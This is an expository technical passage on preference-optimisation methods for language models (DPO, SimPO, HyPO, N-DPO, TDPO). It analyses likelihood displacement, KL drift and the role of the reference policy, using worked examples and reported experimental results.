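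Razin and colleagues isolated the effect in a very small setting. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, where each prompt is a statement and the model agrees or disagrees in one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair, and repeated this for ten prompts. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run.

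| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability at the start and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

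Their explanation is based on how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with a hidden vector that represents the context. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the token vectors are fixed at (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, −1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Adding this to the hidden vector lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, so the gap widens as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. The subtraction cancels whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remaining direction can point towards the opposite answer.

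For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the two responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

short for centered hidden embedding similarity. The theory predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores. They tested this by training on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, chosen at five levels of the score. The order matched perfectly. Winners lost the most log probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained in the lowest. Edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, did not predict the falls.

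The winning responses that gained probability are evidence against the stronger claim that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of winners. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument for this claim, which is that the winners' expected log-ratio is tied to a KL divergence that cannot be negative. The argument assumes that winning responses are distributed like the reference policy's output. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that it is more realistic to assume this of all the responses in the pairs than of the winners alone.

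### Pushing down what is already unlikely

A second mechanism appears in responses of more than one token. After the first token where the winner and the loser differ, the model predicts the rest of each from a different context. The push up on the winner and the push down on the loser then act on separate sets of token scores, so they no longer balance.

Suppose that at one position in the losing response, the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and the response contains the fourth. One gradient step of size 1 against that token, taken directly on the scores, changes the probabilities to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.0002. The fourth token loses less than 0.001, but the top token gains 0.08, nearly all of it from the second and third. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect. If the losing response had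 contained the top token instead, the same step would have cut that token's probability from 0.6 to 0.44 and raised the other three.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), measures where the probability goes. It builds an artificial sequence from the model's most likely token at each position along a winning response. During DPO, this sequence steadily became more likely, while other responses, including winners, became less likely. The sequence need not be fluent, and the thesis links the effect to outputs that keep repeating one phrase. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) concludes that a widening gap between winners and losers can be misleading, since it may come mostly from pushing the losers down. It therefore weakens the push on a losing response once that response has become very unlikely.

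The single-token experiments suggest that squeezing and likelihood displacement are different phenomena, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as the same. Llama-3-8B's top token was "Yes", with a probability of 0.99. Squeezing would have protected it, but its probability fell to 0.03.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, two of which never appeared in the pairs. Winners first gained probability, then lost it, and the unseen responses gained. Yan and colleagues explain this by the gradient with respect to each response's probability, which grows without limit for the loser as its probability nears zero and vanishes for the winner. Part of that contrast comes from measuring in raw probability, since in log probability DPO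 pushes on both responses with equal weight, and the push on both fades. An imbalance remains in the token scores, because a push up on a token already at 0.99 barely moves them, whereas a push down on a token at 0.001 still moves them at nearly full strength.

Both accounts imply that training should go better when the policy itself wrote the losing responses, because those responses start out more likely. Ren's thesis tests an easier substitute, fine-tuning on both the winning and the losing responses before DPO. With ChatGPT as judge, the resulting model won 47 percent of comparisons against the standard pipeline's model before DPO, 69 percent after four epochs of DPO and 67 percent after six. With Claude 3 as judge, it won 47, 60 and 54 percent. The extra fine-tuning also changes the model from which DPO starts, so KL curves from the two pipelines would measure drift from different models.

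### Refusals that turn into compliance

Training on the policy's own responses does not fully protect against this. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of responses that the models had written. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 percent of prompts both responses were refusals, and DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain this, since the only goal of training was refusal.

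Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term for supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of winning responses, also prevented it, but filtering increased refusals more. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

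### What a falling winner does to each measure of drift

When preferred responses lose probability, a few tokens may account for much of the negative mean log-ratio, so its size can be misleading. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, looked at individual tokens after DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10.

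The full-vocabulary KL along winning responses rises instead, by an amount that depends on the token's initial probability. If a token goes from 0.5 to 0.005 and the other tokens gain the lost probability in proportion to their original probabilities, its log-ratio is −4.6 and the reference-first KL at that position is 2.0 nats. If a token starts at 0.001 and its log-probability falls by 10 nats, its log-ratio is −10 but the KL is under 0.01 nats, because neither model was likely to choose it.

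We can learn almost nothing about KL on sampled responses from a fall in the log probability of a long winning response. The policy will almost never write a response with a log probability of −139, and the same is true at −169. The KL depends on what the policy writes instead and how likely the reference was to write it.

Even the true KL does not distinguish harmless displacement from harmful displacement, because a change of spelling can produce a larger KL than a reversed answer. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, mostly in favour of other spellings, which implies a KL divergence of at least 4.3 nats. OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while "Yes" gained, and a shift of that size can occur with a KL of as little as 1.8 nats.

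### Why the optimum stays near the reference and a trained model need not

Suppose DPO had enough labels to learn the true preference rate for every pair of responses that the reference could write. The differences between log-ratios would then all match the differences in reward, and since probabilities must sum to one, the policy would be the optimum of the penalised objective. That optimum has limited drift. The reference pays no penalty, so the optimal policy can only beat it if the reward it gains covers its own penalty. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, and

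$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

Song and colleagues prove this bound for RLHF with a bounded reward model. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the bound is 20 nats.

They also prove that DPO has no such ceiling when the reference fails to cover the space of responses. In their counterexample there are three responses. Suppose the reference gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and DPO moves the policy to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The first two responses, which are the only ones in the data, both have a log-ratio of −0.105. The difference between their log-ratios is still zero, so the loss is the same as it was at the reference, but the KL divergence is infinite. Language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence is large but finite. If the reference gives the third response a log probability of −50,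 the divergence is about 4.7 nats. An online run would sample that response a tenth of the time and incur the KL penalty each time, but DPO never samples it and so applies no penalty.

With good coverage, DPO can come very close to the theoretical target. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) adapted DPO to fast image generators and first tested the method on a one-dimensional problem, using pairs drawn from each generator itself. All four generators ended with a KL divergence of about 0.003 from the target distribution. Pairs can densely cover a one-dimensional space, but no dataset can do this for responses hundreds of tokens long, so the policy's behaviour on responses between the pairs depends on how the network generalises.

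Generalisation can also make it desirable for the winning response's probability to fall. Song and colleagues consider three responses with feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), which are equally likely under the reference policy. Suppose the data only compare the first two and the second wins. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and at one point the probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87. The winner has fallen from 0.33 to 0.12 because the third response has more of the second feature. This is an improvement beyond the data if the third response is the best of the three, but a serious failure if it has a flaw that the features do not capture. The loss on the pairs is the same in both cases.

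### Adding a KL penalty on sampled responses

Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds the missing penalty to DPO. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of pairs, samples responses from the current policy, and adds $\lambda$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, estimated from those responses. This estimate requires only the responses' probabilities under the two models, not labels or a reward model. Sampling makes each step slower than in plain DPO.

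They compared the two methods on the TL;DR summarisation task, with one epoch of training, three random seeds and GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL on sampled responses, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's drift was at least 0.85 nats per token for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. For comparison, the KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for their online story tasks were about 0.25 and 0.42. DPO's drift is direct evidence that a reference inside the loss does not keep sampled KL low. In a longer, five-epoch run, the 2.8B model also stayed closer to its reference with HyPO than with DPO.

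The gain in win rate gives some support to the advice to limit drift. However, HyPO's KL was still high by the standards of online training, and its summaries won less often than PPO's did in earlier work with a similar setup. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 28.4 percent for DPO, when both methods trained only the last four layers.

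### Conserving the pair's total probability

Im and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no sampling. They trace displacement to the cancelled $Z(x)$, because without it nothing in the loss keeps a pair's total probability at its original value. In their example, the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only preference in the data is for B over A. DPO can lower the probabilities of both A and B, which raises C's probability even though C appears in no comparison.

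Their first version of the extra term penalises a change in the pair's total:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

Suppose training makes B four times as likely as A in the example. The policy's probabilities could then be (0.14, 0.56, 0.3) or (0.05, 0.2, 0.75). DPO's loss is the same for both. The penalty is zero for the first, which keeps the pair's total at 0.7, and $1.06\lambda$ for the second, where the total falls to 0.25.

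Whole-response probabilities are too small and too sensitive to length for this to work well on real text. Im and colleagues therefore replace each one with $\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and normalise the DPO loss by length too. They call the result N-DPO. Adding the term to SimPO, a related loss without a reference policy, gives N-SimPO. The term's gradient is concentrated mainly on the least likely tokens. In training, N-DPO kept the winners' likelihood roughly constant on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and made the extreme token log-ratios less extreme, while the overall distribution changed little.

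They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and how much the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks changed from the starting model.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
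| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 5.2%, −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1%, −3.4 | 25.5%, +3.7 | 8.7%, −4.8 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. Its relative gain in win rate on Llama is 15 percent, although the abstract claims more than 20. An ablation without the penalty did worse, so length normalisation alone does not explain the gain. The results for SimPO were mixed. One model's win rate fell while its benchmark scores rose, another showed the reverse, and the third barely changed. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO to raise the winners' probability was not a good substitute. With Llama, this method scored 4.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2, below the starting model's 18.8, though it gave Mistral its best benchmark average.

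These results show that limiting displacement can help, but the term does not limit KL on sampled responses. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and an average token probability of 0.5, and training moves the winner to 0.55 and the loser to 0.45. The sum of the two averages is unchanged, so the penalty is zero, even though the winner's log-probability has risen by 9.5 nats and the loser's has fallen by 10.5. Probability can also move among responses outside the pair without being penalized.

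A term that conserves the total can also conflict with the objective DPO is derived from. In the earlier example of three equally likely responses with rewards 0, 1 and 5, the optimal policy takes nearly all the probability away from the two weaker ones, and only those two are in the data. The term would work against that reduction, so the policy would keep writing the weaker responses.

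## SimPO beside DPO: KL on winning responses at different settings of beta

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) trains on the same kind of preference pairs as DPO, but its loss has no reference policy. Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence on winning responses for both methods and found that SimPO's stayed "reasonably small". A policy trained with SimPO should drift much further than that if the reference were what held a DPO policy near its starting point. Part of the explanation is that the reference has very little effect in DPO's loss.

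### The two losses term by term

SimPO's reward for a response is its average log probability per token under the policy, scaled by $\beta$:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The loss takes the difference between the two rewards and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

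Meng and colleagues chose this reward because it is close to the quantity that guides text generation. DPO's implicit reward can rank responses differently. After they trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback, its implicit reward was higher for the winning response in about 44,200 training pairs. In 48 percent of those pairs, the winning response still had a lower average log probability than the losing one.

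DPO's loss can take the same form if one collects the reference's log probabilities into a single term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right], \qquad \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Because the reference is frozen, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each pair. It affects how hard and how long training pushes on that pair, but not the direction of the push. The reference otherwise matters to DPO only as the model from which training starts, and SimPO starts from the same model.

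| | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a response | Summed log probability | Average log probability per token |
| Amount subtracted from the gap | $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$, different for each pair | $\gamma$, the same for all pairs |
| Weight on a pair at the start | 0.5 for every pair | Varies; 0.83 at $\gamma = 1.6$ if both responses have the same average |
| Gradient from a response | Tends to grow with its length | Divided by its length |
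| Values of $\beta$ in the experiments | 0.01 to 0.1 | 2 to 10 |

Meng and colleagues measured KL on a model trained with a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1.6. With these settings, the weight on a pair falls to 0.5 once the winner's average log probability exceeds the loser's by the target gap, $\gamma/\beta = 0.8$ nats. At that point a typical token in the winner is about 2.2 times as likely as one in the loser. Raising $\beta$ without raising $\gamma$ also shrinks the target gap.

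### What length normalisation and the margin contribute

Meng and colleagues removed each component of SimPO in two settings. In Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback. In Mistral-Instruct, they started from a published chat model, had it write new responses to the UltraFeedback prompts, and ranked those responses with a reward model. They also added SimPO's components to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

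| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |

Length normalisation matters because a summed log probability is lower for a longer response. Suppose the winner has 300 tokens and the loser 200, and the policy gives both an average of −0.8 nats per token. Their totals are −240 and −160, so the winner's is 80 nats lower. Ignoring the margin, even a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives this pair a weight of 0.9997. If the shorter response had won, the weight would be 0.0003. Nearly all the training would come from pairs with a longer winner, and the policy would learn to favour longer responses. DPO largely avoids this because it subtracts the reference's log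 probabilities, so both responses start training with a log-ratio of zero.

The measurements fit this account. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log probability was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. Without normalisation, Mistral-Base's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were a quarter longer, and Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages. Mistral-Instruct's answers became slightly shorter there, but its win rate still fell by 13 points, so excess length cannot be the only harm from removing normalisation.

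On Mistral-Base, length-normalised DPO had a win rate of 21.0 percent and SimPO had 21.5, with standard deviations of about one point. Length normalisation alone could therefore account for SimPO's advantage over standard DPO in that setting, without any benefit from dropping the reference. On Mistral-Instruct, normalisation made DPO worse. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the Mistral-Base pairs that the Mistral-Instruct pairs lack.

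The margin has a less uniform effect. As $\gamma$ rose from 0 to 2.4, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. The average log probability of winning responses fell as $\gamma$ grew, because a larger margin keeps the weight on each pair high for longer. This drop accompanied both the initial rise in win rate and the later decline.

Training directly to keep the probability of winning responses high had mixed results. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised fine-tuning term to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.7 to 64.1 percent. *SimPER* (2025) proposes another remedy, a reference-free loss that balances the gradients from winning and losing responses so that those from losing responses do not dominate.

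### The KL curves on Mistral-Base

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base with DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 and with SimPO at $\beta$ values of 2 and 10. They tracked, over roughly 400 training steps, the KL divergence between policy and reference on winning responses from a held-out set. The higher $\beta$ gave a lower KL for both methods, and the reduction was larger for DPO.

The paper plots the curves on an axis labelled from 0 to 0.6 but does not list the values or explain, in its main text or appendices, how the divergence was computed. Judging by the scale of the axis, the values are probably averages per token. If they were log-ratios summed over whole responses, a change of 0.6 nats would move SimPO's reward for a 300-token response by only $2 \times 0.6/300 = 0.004$, against a target margin of 1.6, and training would have had almost no effect on the pairs. As a per-token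 average, even 0.2 would amount to 60 nats over 300 tokens.

It is harder to determine whether the curves show a true divergence. The full-vocabulary KL along winning responses can't be negative, which would fit an axis that starts at zero. A mean log-ratio would also fit if it kept one sign throughout, or if it were computed as the reference's log probability minus the policy's. Then the curves would show how much probability the winning responses lost, and the policy could have moved a lot elsewhere even where a curve is low.

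Neither measure covers the responses the policy itself generates, which became much longer. Mistral-Base's answers on AlpacaEval 2 had an average length of 914 before preference training, 1,477 after DPO, and 1,868 after SimPO. A policy can double the length of its answers by changing only the few predictions that determine whether an answer ends. Such a change adds little to the KL when it is averaged over all the tokens of a winning response.

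### Putting the two betas on one scale

SimPO divides a response's log probability by its length, so its $\beta$ is not directly comparable to DPO's. For a 300-token response, a SimPO $\beta$ of 2 multiplies the summed log probability by 0.0067, which is less than a DPO $\beta$ of 0.01 does. The table puts all four runs on that scale. Its last column gives the log-probability gap between winner and loser at which the weight on a pair of 300-token responses falls to 0.1. DPO's gaps are measured from the reference policy's gap, and SimPO's from zero. The SimPO rows assume that $\gamma$ stayed at 1.6, which the paper does not state for the run with a $\beta$ of 10.

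| Run | Factor per nat of response log probability | Gap per token at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.73 nats |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.07 nats |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$ | 0.0067 | 1.90 nats |
| SimPO, $\beta = 10$ | 0.033 | 0.38 nats |

In this comparison, DPO's $\beta$ increases tenfold and SimPO's only fivefold. DPO's larger reduction in KL may therefore be due as much to the larger change in $\beta$ as to any difference between the losses. A fairer test would use values of $\beta$ that match in the last column, such as about 0.02 for DPO and 10 for SimPO.

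SimPO with a $\beta$ of 2 also has the most distant target of the four runs. A policy that reached a gap of nearly 2 nats per token on most pairs would have moved far from the reference. If the run's KL stayed small, it was probably because training ended well before most pairs reached that gap.

### When a smaller beta gave better answers

On Mistral-Base, the smaller $\beta$ gave both methods the higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate, even though it also gave the higher KL. This is evidence against treating the lowest KL curve as the best. Meng and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy very close to the reference may not help when the reference is weak. Mistral-Base was weak before preference training, with a win rate of 8.4 percent.

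They observed the opposite on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 26.0 percent and did better with a larger $\beta$, such as 10. Both observations fit the hypothesis, but the two settings differ in more than the quality of the reference. The Llama model wrote its own training pairs, while Mistral-Base learned from other models' responses. SimPO's learning rate was also higher for Llama, at $10^{-6}$ compared with $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for Mistral-Base, so the higher $\beta$ may simply have offset the higher learning rate. Meng and colleagues plotted KL only for Mistral-Base, so it is unclear whether the larger $\beta$ reduced drift on Llama.

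The published win rates for Llama don't isolate the effect of $\beta$ either. SimPO scored 44.7 percent with a $\beta$ of 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 1.4, and 53.7 percent in a later version with a $\beta$ of 10 and a $\gamma$ of 3. The later version also used a stronger reward model to label the pairs, and with the new labels DPO's score rose by almost as much, from 40.3 to 48.2 percent. The target gap per token also fell, from 0.56 to 0.30 nats.

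Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, where a policy reaches a low loss while its text degenerates. The degeneration would not show in the loss, which, as in DPO, depends only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. That gap can stay the same while both responses become less probable.

### Three explanations for the low drift

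Meng and colleagues give three reasons why KL stayed low without a penalty: the learning rate was small, the preference data covered many domains and tasks, and language models are inherently good at learning from new data without forgetting what they knew. They did not vary any of these while measuring KL, so evidence for each has to come from other experiments.

The learning rate has the clearest mechanism for limiting drift. The runs used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in each step. Over 400 steps at $3 \times 10^{-7}$, a single weight would therefore typically move by no more than roughly $10^{-4}$, whatever the loss. Small changes in billions of weights can still add up to a large change in output, so this does not put a ceiling on KL. The published KL curves come from the Mistral-Base run, which had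 the lowest learning rate of SimPO's four settings, so one would expect it to drift the least.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the effect of the learning rate in offline training, using SimPO to train Pythia 1B on the TL;DR summarisation dataset. At $10^{-6}$, a rate that works well for DPO, SimPO over-optimised with every margin they tried from 0 to 2. The log probabilities of the responses fell drastically, and larger margins made the problem worse. At $2 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO performed well. They tracked likelihoods and win rates rather than KL, but the results suggest that much of the protection against over-optimisation that people credit to the reference policy comes from a low learning rate.

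TL;DR is a single, narrow task, and SimPO still trained well on it at the lower learning rate, so stable training does not require diverse data. Diverse data may still widen the range of safe learning rates. Çağatan and Akgün argue that broad data and larger models both make over-optimisation less likely, but their failing runs combined a narrow dataset with a small model, and no run changed only one of them.

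The third reason holds for some models but not others. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ lowered accuracy on school mathematics only slightly, from 78.5 percent to 77.0. At $10^{-6}$, accuracy fell to 57.4 percent. On Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google, accuracy was 87.4 percent both before and after training at $10^{-6}$. Meng and colleagues conclude that the two model families differ in an underlying property.

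The Llama run that lost 21 points has the same win rate as the model trained with a $\beta$ of 10, and appears to be that model. On Mistral-Base, a $\beta$ of 10 gave the lower KL. If it also did on Llama, the lower KL did not prevent the loss.

### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

Two theoretical readings try to explain what takes the place of the reference in SimPO. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, claim that SimPO is DPO with a uniform distribution as its reference. They substitute a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and state that

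$$\gamma = \beta\,\big(\log U(y_w \mid x) - \log U(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

is a constant, which they identify with SimPO's margin.

The substitution does not yield a constant. A uniform distribution gives every token of a vocabulary of size $V$ the probability $1/V$, so a response of $|y|$ tokens has a log probability of $-|y|\log V$. The expression therefore equals

$$\beta\,\big(|y_l| - |y_w|\big)\log V,$$

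which depends on the difference in length. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a $\beta$ of 0.01, it is −10.4 when the winner is 100 tokens longer and +10.4 when the loser is. Dividing each log probability by its length, as SimPO does, turns both into $-\log V$, and their difference is exactly zero. A uniform reference thus gives SimPO with $\gamma = 0$, the version that scored 16.8 percent on Mistral-Base where the full loss scored 21.5.

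Wu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that winners and losers still differ under a uniform policy because the reward model selects them by score. But the loss uses the probability of a response under $U$, not the chance that the reward model picks it as the winner.

For DPO to reproduce a constant positive margin, its reference would have to favour every winner over its loser by the same amount. This is impossible when a prompt has three ranked responses, because if the first leads the second by $\gamma$ and the second leads the third by $\gamma$, the first leads the third by $2\gamma$, not $\gamma$. With one pair per prompt, such a reference could exist, but constructing it would require the preference labels, and it would be far from uniform.

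The claim does hold for the loss without a margin. There, SimPO is length-normalised DPO with a reference that gives every token the same probability, whether the text is fluent or random. Any closeness to the original model must then come from where training starts and how far it goes.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

The derivation by Çağatan and Akgün starts from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, where the policy maximises

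$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi).$$

The optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$, with no reference in front. Solving for the reward gives $\alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ plus a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, as $Z(x)$ does for DPO, and leaves

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi^*(y_w \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi^*(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

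This is SimPO without length normalisation or a margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that neither follows from their derivation and call both post-hoc modifications. The objective they derive is therefore close to the SimPO variant that scored 11.9 percent on Mistral-Base, which dropped length normalisation but kept the margin.

Length normalisation does follow, almost exactly, if one also normalises the entropy bonus. Suppose each response earns $r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the same reward as in the online Pythia runs. Setting the derivative to zero, with $\lambda$ again as the Lagrange multiplier, gives

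$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{|y|} + \lambda.$$

The multiplier cancels between two responses to the same prompt, leaving SimPO's difference in rewards plus $\beta(1/|y_w| - 1/|y_l|)$. For a winning response of 300 tokens and a losing response of 200, at a $\beta$ of 2, this correction is about −0.003, negligible beside a margin of 1.6.

The margin does not fit so easily, because with a positive $\gamma$ the formula is no longer a probability model of preferences. If two responses have equal rewards and $\gamma$ is 1.6, the formula gives each a 17 percent chance of beating the other, so the two chances add to 34 percent instead of 100. Meng and colleagues motivate the margin by its resemblance to those used to train classifiers, where a wider separation between two classes can improve performance on new examples.

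On both theoretical readings, SimPO should drift from the reference. The optimum of an entropy-regularised objective does not depend on the reference, and online runs with this kind of bonus often over-optimised. SimPO, however, learns from a fixed dataset, so it never finds new text that exploits a reward model. Çağatan and Akgün propose that the data and the target margin together stabilise training in place of the reference. This is plausible for the data but doubtful for the margin, since larger margins worsened the failures in their own offline runs at the higher learning rate.

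### How much the reference margins vary in DPO

Çağatan and Akgün base their case for the margin on a measurement of DPO. While training Pythia 1B, they recorded the reference's log-probability margin, $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, and found that it lay in a relatively narrow range. They suggest that offline training may use the reference mainly as a source of bounded margins, which a constant could approximate, rather than as strong control over the policy's distribution.

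The reference enters DPO's loss only as one number per pair, which already supports half of this. The claim that a constant could replace those numbers needs more evidence. The plotted values are averages over batches, which hide variation between pairs. If individual margins had a standard deviation of 30 nats, averages over batches of 64 independent pairs would have a standard deviation of less than 4. TL;DR summaries are also short, and when two responses have the same average log probability per token, the margin between them grows with their difference in length.

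Wu and colleagues plotted the same quantity and drew a less favourable conclusion. It fluctuated randomly during training, and they took this to mean that the reference model is poor at distinguishing winning responses from losing ones. We would expect an average near zero if the reference model generated both responses and could barely distinguish the better one.

The margins also differ in sign. SimPO's $\gamma$ is positive for every pair, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart after the winner has caught up with the loser. DPO's $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is positive only when the reference already favours the winner. Çağatan and Akgün describe the reference's contribution as typically negative but small. If they mean the log-probability margin they plot, the reference in DPO lowers the target for a typical pair, while SimPO's margin raises it.

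Adding a fixed margin to DPO did not help on either Mistral model. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, which already supplies a margin that, unlike a constant, varies with each pair. Çağatan and Akgün note that SimPO treats all pairs as equally difficult, so a large margin can push the model hardest on pairs it has no good way to separate.

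## Losses between DPO and SimPO: TDPO, AlphaDPO and conditional references

DPO and SimPO both subtract a margin from the gap between two scores. SimPO uses the same constant margin for every pair, while DPO computes a fixed margin for each pair from the frozen reference. Several later losses fall between the two, with margins that change with the policy or that use the reference only for some pairs. If gradients pass through a margin that depends on the policy, the margin changes the direction of a pair's gradient as well as its size.

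### A margin made of KL divergences

Zeng, Liu and colleagues noticed that DPO's full-vocabulary KL grows much faster along losing responses than along winning ones. They proposed the TDPO loss in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* to restrain this growth.

They treat each token as a separate decision. Write $s$ for the prompt and the text so far, and $Q(s,z)$ for the expected reward if the next token is $z$ and the reference policy writes the rest. With a KL penalty at each token, the best next-token distribution is again the reference reweighted by an exponential, so

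$$Q(s,z) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

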